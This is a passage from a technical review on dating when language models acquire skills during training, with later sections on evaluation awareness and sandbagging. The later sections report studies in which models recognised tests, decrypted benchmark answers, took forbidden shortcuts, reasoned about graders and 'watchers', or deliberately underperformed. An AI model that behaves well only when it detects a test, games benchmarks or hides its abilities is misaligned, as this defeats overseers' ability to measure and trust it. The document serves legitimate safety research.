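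The share of time a run spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in when the network learned the task. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation uses the whole run, and a run that learns late naturally spends more time in the earlier states. On an image classification task where every run passed through the same states, these shares explained only 9% of the variation.

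The states also don't correspond to named skills. Hu and colleagues still dated learning to the first point at which accuracy on new examples passed a threshold, which was 90% for the addition task. For a language model, researchers could at most use a change of state to decide where to save more checkpoints and test more skills.

### Accuracy thresholds and the Implicit Curriculum study

The simplest way to date a skill is to choose a threshold accuracy and find the first checkpoint that passes it. This method doesn't require estimates of guess or slip probabilities, but it ignores how uncertain each score is.

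Liu and colleagues used thresholds to test the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which is that models learn skills in a similar order and learn simple tasks no later than the tasks that combine them. They used 91 tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying text or naming a country's capital. The other 38, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", combine simple operations. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model had roughly 20 checkpoints, which cover at most the first trillion tokens of training.

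They compared the order in which each pair of models acquired the skills, counting a skill as acquired once accuracy reached 80%. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs, and the lowest was 0.64. The text describes nine models, which would make only 36 pairs, but the results table lists ten, including a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters that is missing from the text. Copying came early in all the models, followed by changes of case, word forms such as plurals, and then translation.

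Simple tasks were learned before the tasks that combine them, as expected, in 54 of 76 cases. The 22 exceptions were 19 weak inversions, in which the combined task was learned before one of its parts, and 3 strong inversions, in which it was learned before both. The paper doesn't explain how 38 combined tasks give 76 cases.

The figure of 54 may overstate the evidence for a built-up order. Liu and colleagues date every task that never passes the threshold to just after the end of training, so a combined task that a model never learns counts as keeping the expected order. This may be common, since 12 of the 38 combined tasks require a reversed word, such as "gninnur", as the answer, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero. The same rule can raise the correlations between models, because tasks that two models both fail to learn come last in both orders.

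Agreement also depends heavily on the type of threshold. A fixed threshold is the same for every model, while a relative one is a share of the model's own best score on the task. The study's appendix compares several rules, using nine models and 36 pairs:

| Rule for the acquisition point | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy passes 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy passes 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
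| Accuracy reaches half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy reaches 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues argue that relative thresholds are misleading for weak models. If a model never gets more than 10% of a task right, a threshold of half its best score would be met at 5%, when the model can hardly do the task. This is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds for dating when a skill becomes usable.

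But the drop also suggests that the high correlations under fixed thresholds may come partly from the same tasks being hard for different models, and less from models improving on tasks in the same order. If a model eventually gets every item of a task right, half its best score is 50% accuracy, so the two rules can differ only on tasks that a model never fully learns. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the comparison with only the tasks that every model eventually masters.

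Small tasks add noise to the dates. The tasks have between 5 and 1,000 items, and basic arithmetic has only 10. A model with a true accuracy of 70% has a 15% chance of getting at least nine of ten items right, which passes the 80% threshold. If the errors are independent, a model that stays at 70% for five checkpoints has about a 55% chance of passing at least once. Using the first pass would then date the skill too early. Requiring three passes in a row makes this much less likely.

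### Predicting learning curves from internal activity

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the learning curve of a combined task without testing any checkpoints on it. They first gave the model examples of each task and recorded its internal activity just before it answered. They then averaged this activity over the prompts the model answered correctly to get one list of numbers per task, called a function vector. For one model, they used only the activity of a few selected components.

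They then held out one combined task at a time and predicted its accuracy at each checkpoint from the accuracy on the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar function vectors. They did this for 26 combined tasks in nine models:

| Tasks used for the prediction | Average R², by model | Average error in accuracy, by model |
|---|---|---|
| All other tasks | 0.68 to 0.84 | 7 to 20 percentage points |
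| Simple tasks only | 0.49 to 0.86 | 19 to 32 percentage points |

With only simple tasks, the average error rose for every model, from about 11 to 24 points overall. R² fell for seven models but rose slightly for two. The two measures can disagree because R² here is a squared correlation, which measures whether the predicted curve has the right shape. A curve that is 20 points too low throughout can still have a perfect R². An error of that size could easily change when the curve passes 80%, so the average error matters more for dating a skill.

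The researchers conclude that combined tasks have something in common that their simple parts don't capture. Learning to chain two operations could be a skill of its own. But the full set of tasks also contains tasks similar to each held-out one. A method given the accuracy curve for translating into Spanish and capitalising could predict the curve for the French version without capturing much about how skills combine.

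Even when all the other tasks were used, the predictions varied in quality. In one OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters, the predicted curve had an R² of 0.99 for translating from French and capitalising, but 0.51 for translating into French and capitalising. Learning curves also tend to rise, so almost any two will correlate, and the average curve of all the other tasks would therefore be a useful baseline.

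Developers can't use the method to predict a skill before it appears, because it needs prompts that the model already answers correctly. If they find a new skill in a finished model, the method could save them from testing every old checkpoint.

### Dating skills without a list

Thresholds and knowledge tracing can date only the skills that researchers have thought to test. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model of neural scaling, an early attempt to do without a list of skills chosen in advance. They assumed that models learn many separate skills, called quanta, roughly in order of how much each reduces the total loss. The smooth improvement of larger models would then be the sum of many small jumps. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have to find the quanta afterwards, and that the results often don't match skills people recognise. Another difficulty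 is that predicting a single token may require several skills, so its loss can fall at several times.

Kangaslahti and colleagues designed their method, POLCA, to deal with this second difficulty. The loss on a token changes because training moves the model's weights. POLCA splits that movement into directions, each of which is a fixed combination of changes to many weights, and works out how much each direction contributed. It has four steps:

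1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, apart from directions already on the list. Drop any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole of training.
2. For every token and every short stretch of training, multiply the slope of the token's loss along a direction by the distance that the weights moved in that direction. If the slope is 2 and the weights moved by −0.1, this direction lowered the loss by about 0.2. A small correction allows for curvature.
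3. Add up these changes over training, which gives one curve for each token in each direction.
4. For each direction, drop the tokens whose curve rises overall and group the others by the shape of their curves. Tokens that fit no group stay ungrouped.

A token can belong to different groups in different directions, so the method can represent a token that requires several skills.

For three-digit addition, the researchers compared POLCA with other ways of splitting the loss in a model with 9 million parameters. They looked for a group made up of digits that involve a carry, and for groups whose loss changed most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off:

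| How the researchers split the loss | Largest share of carries in any group | Groups with their sharpest change after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 51% | 0% |
| By single weights | 79% | 2% |
| Along random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

Even random directions gave a group in which 90% of the digits involved a carry, so the choice of directions affected this result less than it affected the number of late changes. The 97% group contained only 74% of the carries that the method had grouped in that direction. Without labels for the carries, the researchers would have had to examine the groups from all 50 directions to find the 97% group.

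The team trained its English model on Wikipedia and kept 26 directions. In 22 of them, at least one group of tokens had a simple grammatical description, such as words that follow a comma. Comparing these with random groups would show how often such descriptions arise by chance. In one direction, the loss on phrases that rename a noun moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases in lists. A weight change that helps with one pattern can therefore temporarily hurt another, and averaging the loss over both would hide this.

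To date a group's breakthrough, Kangaslahti and colleagues subtract the change in the curve just before each point from the change just after it. They pick the point where the result is largest and describe it as the start of the breakthrough. But for a falling loss, the formula as printed picks the end of the drop, where the curve levels off. The start is where the result is most negative. The method also picks a point on every curve, even one with no real jump.

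POLCA's groups provide less information than a Q-matrix. A Q-matrix has an entry for every item and skill, while POLCA left out an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 digits in each direction before grouping. A Q-matrix also specifies which items require a skill, so researchers can write new items that require it and predict which checkpoints will fail them. A POLCA group shows only that the loss on its tokens changed in a similar way. The directions are also specific to one training run, so there is no obvious way to match groups across models, or to tell whether groups in two directions reflect the same skill. In the addition model, for example, three groups each consisted of at least 90% carries.

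The groups could still suggest new columns for a Q-matrix. Researchers would have to name what the tokens in a group share, write items that require it, and check whether success on those items rises around the time the group's loss falls.

### What each method calls the acquisition point

The methods measure different events, so their dates can differ even when none of them has made a mistake:

| Method | Acquisition point | What it requires |
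|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tracing | The first checkpoint at which the mastery estimate passes a chosen level, such as 0.95 | A Q-matrix, and guess and slip chances |
| Moment of learning | The checkpoint at which the model most probably first had the skill | The same, plus answers from later checkpoints |
| Hidden states of the weights | None for a named skill, only a change in the state of the whole network | The weights, from many runs |
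| Fixed threshold | The first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a set level | A list of tasks |
| Relative threshold | The first checkpoint at which accuracy reaches a share of the model's best score | A list of tasks, and the rest of the run |
| POLCA | The sharpest change in a group's loss along one direction | The weights, and very frequent checkpoints |

In the earlier example of a run that gets one, three, four and five items right, accuracy reaches half its best level at checkpoint 2 and 80% of that level at checkpoint 3. The knowledge tracing estimate from the answers so far passes 0.95 at checkpoint 4. Developers who want an early warning of a skill such as recognising a test might choose a low threshold and accept some false alarms. Researchers who want to know whether one skill comes before another should check that the order is the same under several dating rules.

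No rule can date a skill more precisely than the gap between checkpoints. Liu and colleagues give their spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 evenly spaced checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart. Reporting an interval is safer, from the last checkpoint that clearly lacks the skill to the first that clearly has it. If the training run can be repeated, saving more checkpoints inside that interval can narrow it.

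## When models learn to recognise that they are being tested

Developers test a model before release and assume it will behave in much the same way in ordinary use. A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from ordinary use evaluation awareness. It is one part of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in.

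Some safety arguments depend on a model lacking this knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* treats it as a prerequisite for scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing a goal that the developer doesn't share. The paper argues that a model that fails tests of the prerequisites very likely can't scheme successfully in deployment. This argument no longer works once a model has these skills, so developers would want to know at which checkpoint it acquires them.

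Recognising a test can also spoil a simple measurement of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp is meant to measure how well models find obscure information on the web, and answers obtained by decryption don't measure that.

### How researchers measure it

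In early work, Laine and colleagues (2023) asked models directly whether an input came from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, testing or deployment (*Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs*). Only the most capable models of the time did better than chance. *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024) introduced the full Situational Awareness Dataset, which has over 13,000 questions in seven categories. Several later studies use a set of 400 of these questions, half from tests and half from deployment.

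Researchers now use four main kinds of measure:

| Measure | What researchers do | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Ask the model whether a prompt or transcript comes from a test | The model may judge by format, or may not answer in the requested form |
| Probe | Train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity | The probe may pick up differences in topic, style or length |
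| Statements in reasoning | Count how often the text a model writes before its answer mentions a test | The model may recognise a test without mentioning it |
| Change in behaviour | Compare the model's actions when a task looks more or less like a test | Behaviour may change for another reason |

The first white-box study (one that looks inside the model) was *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). It found that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes also classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that these tests look artificial.

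Statements about being tested in a model's reasoning are easier to collect, but a model can stop making them and still be able to recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both could tell tests from deployment when asked. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026) trained models to use a Python notation more often in tests than in deployment. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The model still used the notation 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a second, smaller model, the remaining difference was 65 percentage points.

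Developers ultimately care about how models behave. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by peralice, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when an added line identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers a single task and measures how the models respond when told about a test. A model could respond strongly to such a line and still be poor at recognising tests without it.

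According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic has an investigator review its audit transcripts with interpretability tools. A judge then scores whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the scoring threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the safety results.

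### Whether it is one skill

If all these measures reflected one skill, models that scored high on one should usually score high on the others. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) checked this with 37 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They compared six measures, and only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was statistically significant. The ability to classify conversations as tests had a correlation of −0.11 with the strength of a probe's signal and −0.18 with the ability to recognise tests without help from the format.

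This is good evidence against a single strong skill behind all six measures, but it doesn't show that the measures are unrelated. With about 33 models, a measured correlation of −0.18 is compatible with true values between roughly −0.5 and 0.2. Most models also scored near chance on the test that controlled for format, and a measure on which few models succeed can't correlate strongly with anything.

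Models that classified conversations better changed their responses to harmful requests less when the researchers reworded the setting, for example by calling it hypothetical. This was the only significant correlation (−0.79), and it was nearly as strong when the researchers controlled for model size and when they looked only at instruction-tuned models. One possible explanation is that more thorough post-training improves both classification and consistency.

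The rewording experiment also shows that changes in behaviour are hard to interpret. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original harmful requests. They complied with 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and with 12.2% when it described the situation as real. If the models were more careful because they recognised a test, the two additions should have had opposite effects. Both lowered compliance, which may be because they made the request seem more serious.

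Nayan and colleagues' clearest result is that several models that seemed good at detecting tests were relying on the format of a benchmark. In a classification task with 500 conversations, the best model reached an AUC of 0.714 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then used prompts in which format and purpose varied separately. On these prompts, an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters fell from 0.676 to 0.508, a Llama 3.1 model fell from 0.644 to 0.491, and no model scored above 0.622.

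There is only limited evidence that the models' internals were more robust than their answers. When the researchers reworded questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, the Gemma model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while a probe of its internals kept an AUC of at least 0.98. However, they had trained that probe on other questions from the same dataset. A probe built from separate pairs of prompts reached only 0.71 on the original questions, even at its best layer (one of the steps in which a model processes text). The first probe's high score may therefore depend largely on features peculiar to the dataset.

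### A Q-matrix for format and purpose

The prompts that separate format from purpose come from *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026). They fall into four groups: benchmark questions in their usual format, ordinary user requests, user requests that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions, and opening lines from the dialogues in MuTual, a conversational benchmark.

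This design translates directly into a Q-matrix with one column for recognising benchmark format and another for recognising a test's purpose. Suppose a checkpoint has to say whether each prompt comes from a test. Where a row has two 1s, either skill is enough. The success rates are invented and assume a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.5:

| Prompt | Recognises benchmark format | Recognises a test's purpose | Success with neither skill | Success with format only | Success with purpose only |
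|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question in its usual format | 1 | 1 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Opening line of a test dialogue | 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| User request as typed | 1 | 1 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| User request rewritten as a benchmark question | 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 90% |

A checkpoint with neither skill and a checkpoint that recognises only format both average 50%, so distinguishing them requires the pattern across rows, not just a single accuracy score. Nayan and colleagues report that the Gemma and Llama models got more than 90% of the benchmark questions right but almost none of the rewritten user requests, which closely matches the format-only profile.

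The table also violates an assumption of most diagnosis models, that an extra skill never lowers the chance of success. A checkpoint that learns to recognise format drops from 50% to 10% on two of the four kinds of prompt, because format points to the wrong answer on those prompts. Under a standard model, this drop would count as a loss of ability, even though the checkpoint has gained a skill.

Researchers could avoid the problem by showing two prompts at a time:

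| Pair of prompts | Question | Recognises benchmark format | Recognises a test's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two multiple-choice questions, one from a benchmark and one rewritten from a user request | Which comes from a test? | 0 | 1 |
| Two conversational prompts, one from a test and one from a user | Which comes from a test? | 0 | 1 |
| Two user requests, one rewritten as multiple choice | Which looks like a benchmark question? | 1 | 0 |
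| A benchmark question and a user request as typed | Which comes from a test? | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows, both prompts have the same format, so a checkpoint that recognises only format must guess and scores 50%. The first three rows each require a single skill, which makes the two skills much easier to tell apart. In the last row, either skill is again enough.

It is harder to find prompts that contain evidence of their purpose. The opening line of an everyday dialogue gives a model almost no evidence that it comes from a benchmark, and a user request rewritten as multiple choice looks like a test to anyone. Low scores on these prompts show that models rely on format, but they don't show that models would miss better evidence of purpose. Suitable items might pair a real office task with a staged one in which an inbox of only three emails contains proof of fraud.

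The same weakness affects Devbunova's most encouraging result. A probe trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests wrongly flagged 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and flagged none of the dialogue lines. After training on all four groups, the probe flagged 7.2% of the rewritten requests and all of the dialogue lines. Devbunova concludes that the probe can learn the underlying concept when format no longer predicts the answer. But the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, and the dialogue lines were shorter than the rest, so a probe that had learned to recognise the sources would do just as well.

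The "purpose" column may need splitting, because recognising that something is a test differs from knowing what it tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective changed the rate in the opposite direction.

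*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) found a similar distinction in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. Sometimes the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. A count of all mentions of testing would combine two beliefs associated with very different rates of compliance.

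### When it appears in OLMo 3

Researchers can use OLMo 3 to study when a model learns this skill because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a May 2026 paper by Aranguri and Bloom from the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, gave them a reason to examine these checkpoints. About 3% to 6% of the responses it studied mentioned a possible test, and harmful requests were refused 3 to 18 percentage points more often in these responses than in the others. The rate of mentions nearly doubled between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, which differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

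In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured how often the model's reasoning considered that it might be in a test, and how this rate changed during training. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 harmful or adversarial prompts, sampled eight responses to each, and used a language model to judge whether the reasoning considered this possibility.

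Mentions of a test were rare throughout pretraining, appearing in only about 1.2% of reasoning traces at the last checkpoint. Over the same period, the share of responses with a properly formatted reasoning trace rose from 0% to 68%. A checkpoint that can't write a reasoning trace can't mention a test in one, so the rate of mentions among all responses could rise simply because the model had learned the format. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore also report the rate among properly formatted traces alone.

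The rate was already high early in supervised fine-tuning, then fell slightly. It dropped sharply after preference optimisation. During reinforcement learning it rose again, by about half on average across five benchmarks and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress, a benchmark with more realistic prompts.

The training data explain part of this pattern. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared the answers to 6,735 safety prompts used in both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Mentions of a test appeared in 21% of the fine-tuning answers, which came from the model DeepSeek-R1. In the preference optimisation data, they appeared in 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones. OLMo 3 may have picked up the habit from DeepSeek-R1 during fine-tuning.

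The fall after preference optimisation is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that the model learned to mention tests less because most preferred answers don't mention them. But preference optimisation rewards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, and the preferred answers mentioned tests five times as often. That difference alone should have raised the rate. Another feature of the preferred answers, such as a different style of reasoning, may have outweighed it.

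All 444 prompts came from tests, so the study can't show how often the same checkpoints would mention a test in reply to an ordinary request. A checkpoint that mentioned tests in every reply would score high even if it couldn't tell a test from an ordinary request. To check whether mentions went with different behaviour, Bharadwaj and Kirk compared responses to the same Fortress question with and without a mention. Using the same question separates the effect of a mention from the effect of a question that looks especially like a test. The difference in refusals generally grew during reinforcement learning but varied a lot between checkpoints.

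### Why a second study found a different pattern

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied two sizes of OLMo 3 at the end of each training stage. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. They then tested whether the probe could separate real user requests from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

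The probe could already do this in the base models. It improved after supervised fine-tuning and changed little after that. They also had a judge score statements in responses to 1,000 MASK questions. The table sets their results beside those of Bharadwaj and Kirk, with the last two columns showing the share of responses in which Heidari and colleagues' judge found any sign of awareness:

| End of stage | Mentions in Bharadwaj and Kirk | Heidari and colleagues' probe | Signs of awareness, 7 billion parameters | Signs of awareness, 32 billion parameters |
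|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 1.2% | Separates the prompts | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Much higher | Better | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference optimisation | Much lower | About the same | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | Higher again | About the same | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found few statements about being tested in the base model, more after fine-tuning, and an increase during reinforcement learning in the larger model. Heidari and colleagues report stability after fine-tuning, but this refers to the probe results rather than the statements. The studies conflict mainly over preference optimisation, during which statements fell sharply in one study but changed little in the other's larger model.

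The prompts may account for much of this. Harmful requests look like tests of a model's boundaries more often than questions about honesty do. Preference optimisation may also have changed how OLMo 3 reasons about harmful requests in particular.

The judges also counted different things. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower score when in doubt, and nearly all the signs of awareness it found were "weak or ambiguous". In the larger model, clearer signs fell from 0.53% of responses in the base model to 0.13% after reinforcement learning, or from about 16 to about 4 responses out of 3,000. Heidari and colleagues also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write much more than that, so the judge would have missed any later sign of awareness.

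The difference between the probe and the statements is easier to explain. A base model learns to predict both exam papers and chat logs, and it has to tell them apart to do this well. A probe could pick up that distinction long before the model relates it to its own situation. The researchers argue that their matched pairs make this unlikely, but MASK questions still differ from user requests in topic, style and length. On individual prompts, the probe's scores correlated with the judge's at less than 0.19. We therefore can't infer when the statements began from when the probe's signal appeared, or vice versa.

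### Reasoning about grading during reinforcement learning

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, 2026) also found an increase during reinforcement learning, in a more capable model, o3. The study covered part of o3's training, before any safety training. On tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), the share of responses that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model had not trained on tasks of this kind. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model hadn't simply started to mention alignment tests everywhere.

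The researchers also tracked a broader category they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that the task doesn't mention. For example, the model speculated about hidden tests that might run after it submitted a program. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because in one task about falsifying records, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

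Reinforcement learning could plausibly teach a model to recognise that it is being tested. If guessing how a program will score its answer leads to higher scores, training makes such guesses more likely. The same reasoning could then appear in safety tests, even if no one trained the model on those tests.

The results also show why plotting how often a model mentions being tested can mislead. During training, o3 began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for the systems that might be grading it. A judge that looked only for words like "test" would have missed some of this reasoning. In the records task, metagaming fell from 54.9% near the end of this training to 2.7% in the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI says it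 can't yet distinguish between these explanations.

### Model size or post-training

Researchers disagree about whether this ability comes mainly from making models larger. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues argued that it does. They used probes on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the signal the probes detected grew with model size, following a power law.

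Several choices weaken this result. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, arguing that Qwen had probably seen some benchmarks in training. They also scored each model by its best layer, the one with an AUC furthest from 0.5 in either direction. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances of an extreme score.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more model sizes within each family and found no such curve. In Qwen 2.5, the best probe's AUC was 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, 0.69 at 7 billion and 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, the best probe's AUC fell from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. Two checks for memorised questions gave no sign that Qwen had seen this dataset, which undermines the reason for excluding Qwen.

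Manek's results also show how much a model's apparent ability to recognise tests depends on the measure. The smallest Llama 3.2 model had the strongest probe signal, at 0.87, but it correctly classified only 51% of the questions to which it gave a usable answer, and those were just 60% of the total. Part of its problem was following instructions, which also confounds the results for OLMo's early checkpoints.

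Nayan and colleagues conclude that post-training matters more than size. Instruction tuning raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by only about 0.07. But their models ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and at that rate a 64-fold increase would raise AUC by about 0.13, which is within the range of the gains from instruction tuning. Some of those gains may also come from models getting better at answering classification questions in general.

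The comparison between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 is stronger evidence that post-training can have a large effect, because both models are the same size. It doesn't rule out an effect of size, which may also influence which skill a model uses. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to explain why they thought a prompt was a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial details. In models with around 12 billion, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% concerned the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model remembered.

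This would fit a Q-matrix in which small models have only the format skill and larger ones start to acquire the other skill. But a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The larger models in Nayan and colleagues' study also didn't do better when format was no help, and the best score in that case came from a Gemma 3 model with only 1 billion parameters.

### What a diagnosis model would add

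Each of these studies plots one curve per measure, and several changes in the model could move that curve. The fall in mentions after preference optimisation, for example, could mean that the model became worse at recognising tests, or that it recognises them as well as before but mentions them less. Suppose mentions fall from 12% to 4%. If success on pairs that require the purpose skill stays at 80%, the model probably still recognises tests but mentions them less. If success falls to 55%, the model has probably lost much of the skill.

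Researchers could give the paired questions to every released OLMo 3 checkpoint, along with control questions in the same form but on a different subject, such as which of two prompts is about cooking. The Q-matrix would have a third column for the skill of answering questions in this form, which every item would require. If accuracy on the control and purpose questions rose together after supervised fine-tuning, the model might only have learned to answer in the requested form. If the model already did well on the control questions and improved only on the purpose questions, fine-tuning would be a much better candidate for the stage at which it learned to recognise a prompt's purpose.

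Mentions of a test should stay outside the Q-matrix, because they depend partly on a model's habits. Researchers could record these mentions for test prompts and ordinary requests, then compare them with the estimated skills. A checkpoint that mentions tests more often without getting better at the paired questions has probably acquired a habit of mentioning them, perhaps from its training data.

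This would take many items, since a model can get half the paired questions right by guessing. With 20 questions and a threshold of 15 right answers, a checkpoint without the skill would pass about 2% of the time, and one that gets 90% of such questions right on average would pass about 99% of the time. OLMo 3 alone has too few distinct profiles to estimate the items' properties, but the 37 models that Nayan and colleagues tested could help. They include base and instruction-tuned versions from several families, so some may recognise format but not purpose.

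The estimates would also rely on each checkpoint answering as well as it can, but a model that recognises these questions as a test of its awareness might have a reason to underperform.

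## When a model answers below its ability

Sandbagging breaks the assumption that a checkpoint answers as well as it can. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) define it as a model concealing its true capabilities. They warn that developers who underestimate a dangerous ability may release a model with too few safeguards.

A model can withhold an ability without planning to. Taylor and colleagues point out that training meant to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it. Scores on the dangerous items fall in either case, so it is hard to tell removal from hiding by searching over checkpoints.

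Deliberate withholding is also a skill, or probably several. The model has to recognise which answers matter, give wrong ones that look plausible, and keep its written reasoning from revealing the attempt. Researchers would like to estimate when a model learns this skill, as they do for other skills, but a model that uses it can distort their estimates of all its other skills.

### A slip that isn't random

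In the DINA model, an item's slip probability is the same for every checkpoint that has the required skills. But withholding depends on what the language model infers its answer will be used for, so it can increase from one checkpoint to the next and affect some items much more than others.

Suppose a model has mastered a skill and gets 90% of the four-option items right when it tries. When it withholds, it gets 25% right, the same as a model that lacks the skill and guesses. At one checkpoint it tries on every item, and at the next it withholds on half of them. Its expected success rate is now:

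0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 25% = 57.5%

On 40 items, this means 36 right answers at the first checkpoint and 23 at the second. With a slip chance of 0.1, a guess chance of 0.25 and a 5% chance of forgetting between checkpoints, knowledge tracing gives a mastery estimate that falls from above 99% to 14%. The result wrongly indicates forgetting, since the model has forgotten nothing. With these values, the answers count as evidence against mastery once the model withholds on more than about 44% of the items.

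Re-estimating the slip chance for the second checkpoint doesn't solve the problem. A slip chance of 42.5% would fit the answers but wouldn't show why the errors occurred. If the model withheld on every item, the slip chance would have to be 75%. Slip and guess would then add up to 100%, and the answers would carry no information about the skill. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching page on knowledge tracing, lists a proposal to keep both values below 50%. Under that limit, the method would have to treat the answers as evidence of a missing skill.

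Withholding can also make one skill look like two. Suppose half of the 40 items are about hazardous chemicals and half about harmless ones, and the model withholds only on the hazardous half. It gets 5 of those 20 right and 18 of the other 20. A search based on learning curves would probably split the skill in two and label one part as forgotten. Checking the split on a second training run wouldn't reveal the error if both runs included the same safety training.

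### Low effort in educational tests

Researchers who test students have a milder version of this problem. According to *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, achievement tests rely on people doing their best, which they are least likely to do when the result has few consequences for them. Some students answer too quickly to have considered the question, which researchers call rapid guessing. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026) cites rates from under 1% to nearly 20% in large assessments.

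Even a fairly small share of low-effort answers can lower a group's average score. *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that the average falls by about 0.2 standard deviations once such answers exceed 6.25% of the total on an easy test, or 12.5% on a harder one. The effect is larger on easy tests because a guess replaces an answer that would probably have been right. For the same reason, withholding should lower estimates most for the skills that a checkpoint has mastered best.

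A common remedy is the effort-moderated model of Wise and DeMars, which uses a different formula for answers given without effort:

P(correct) = F × P(correct when trying) + (1 − F) × 1/h

F is 1 if the test-taker spent at least a minimum time on the item and 0 otherwise, and h is the number of options. This effectively leaves out the low-effort answers. If researchers knew which 20 answers the language model had withheld, they could use the other 20, of which 18 are right, and the mastery estimate would return to above 99%.

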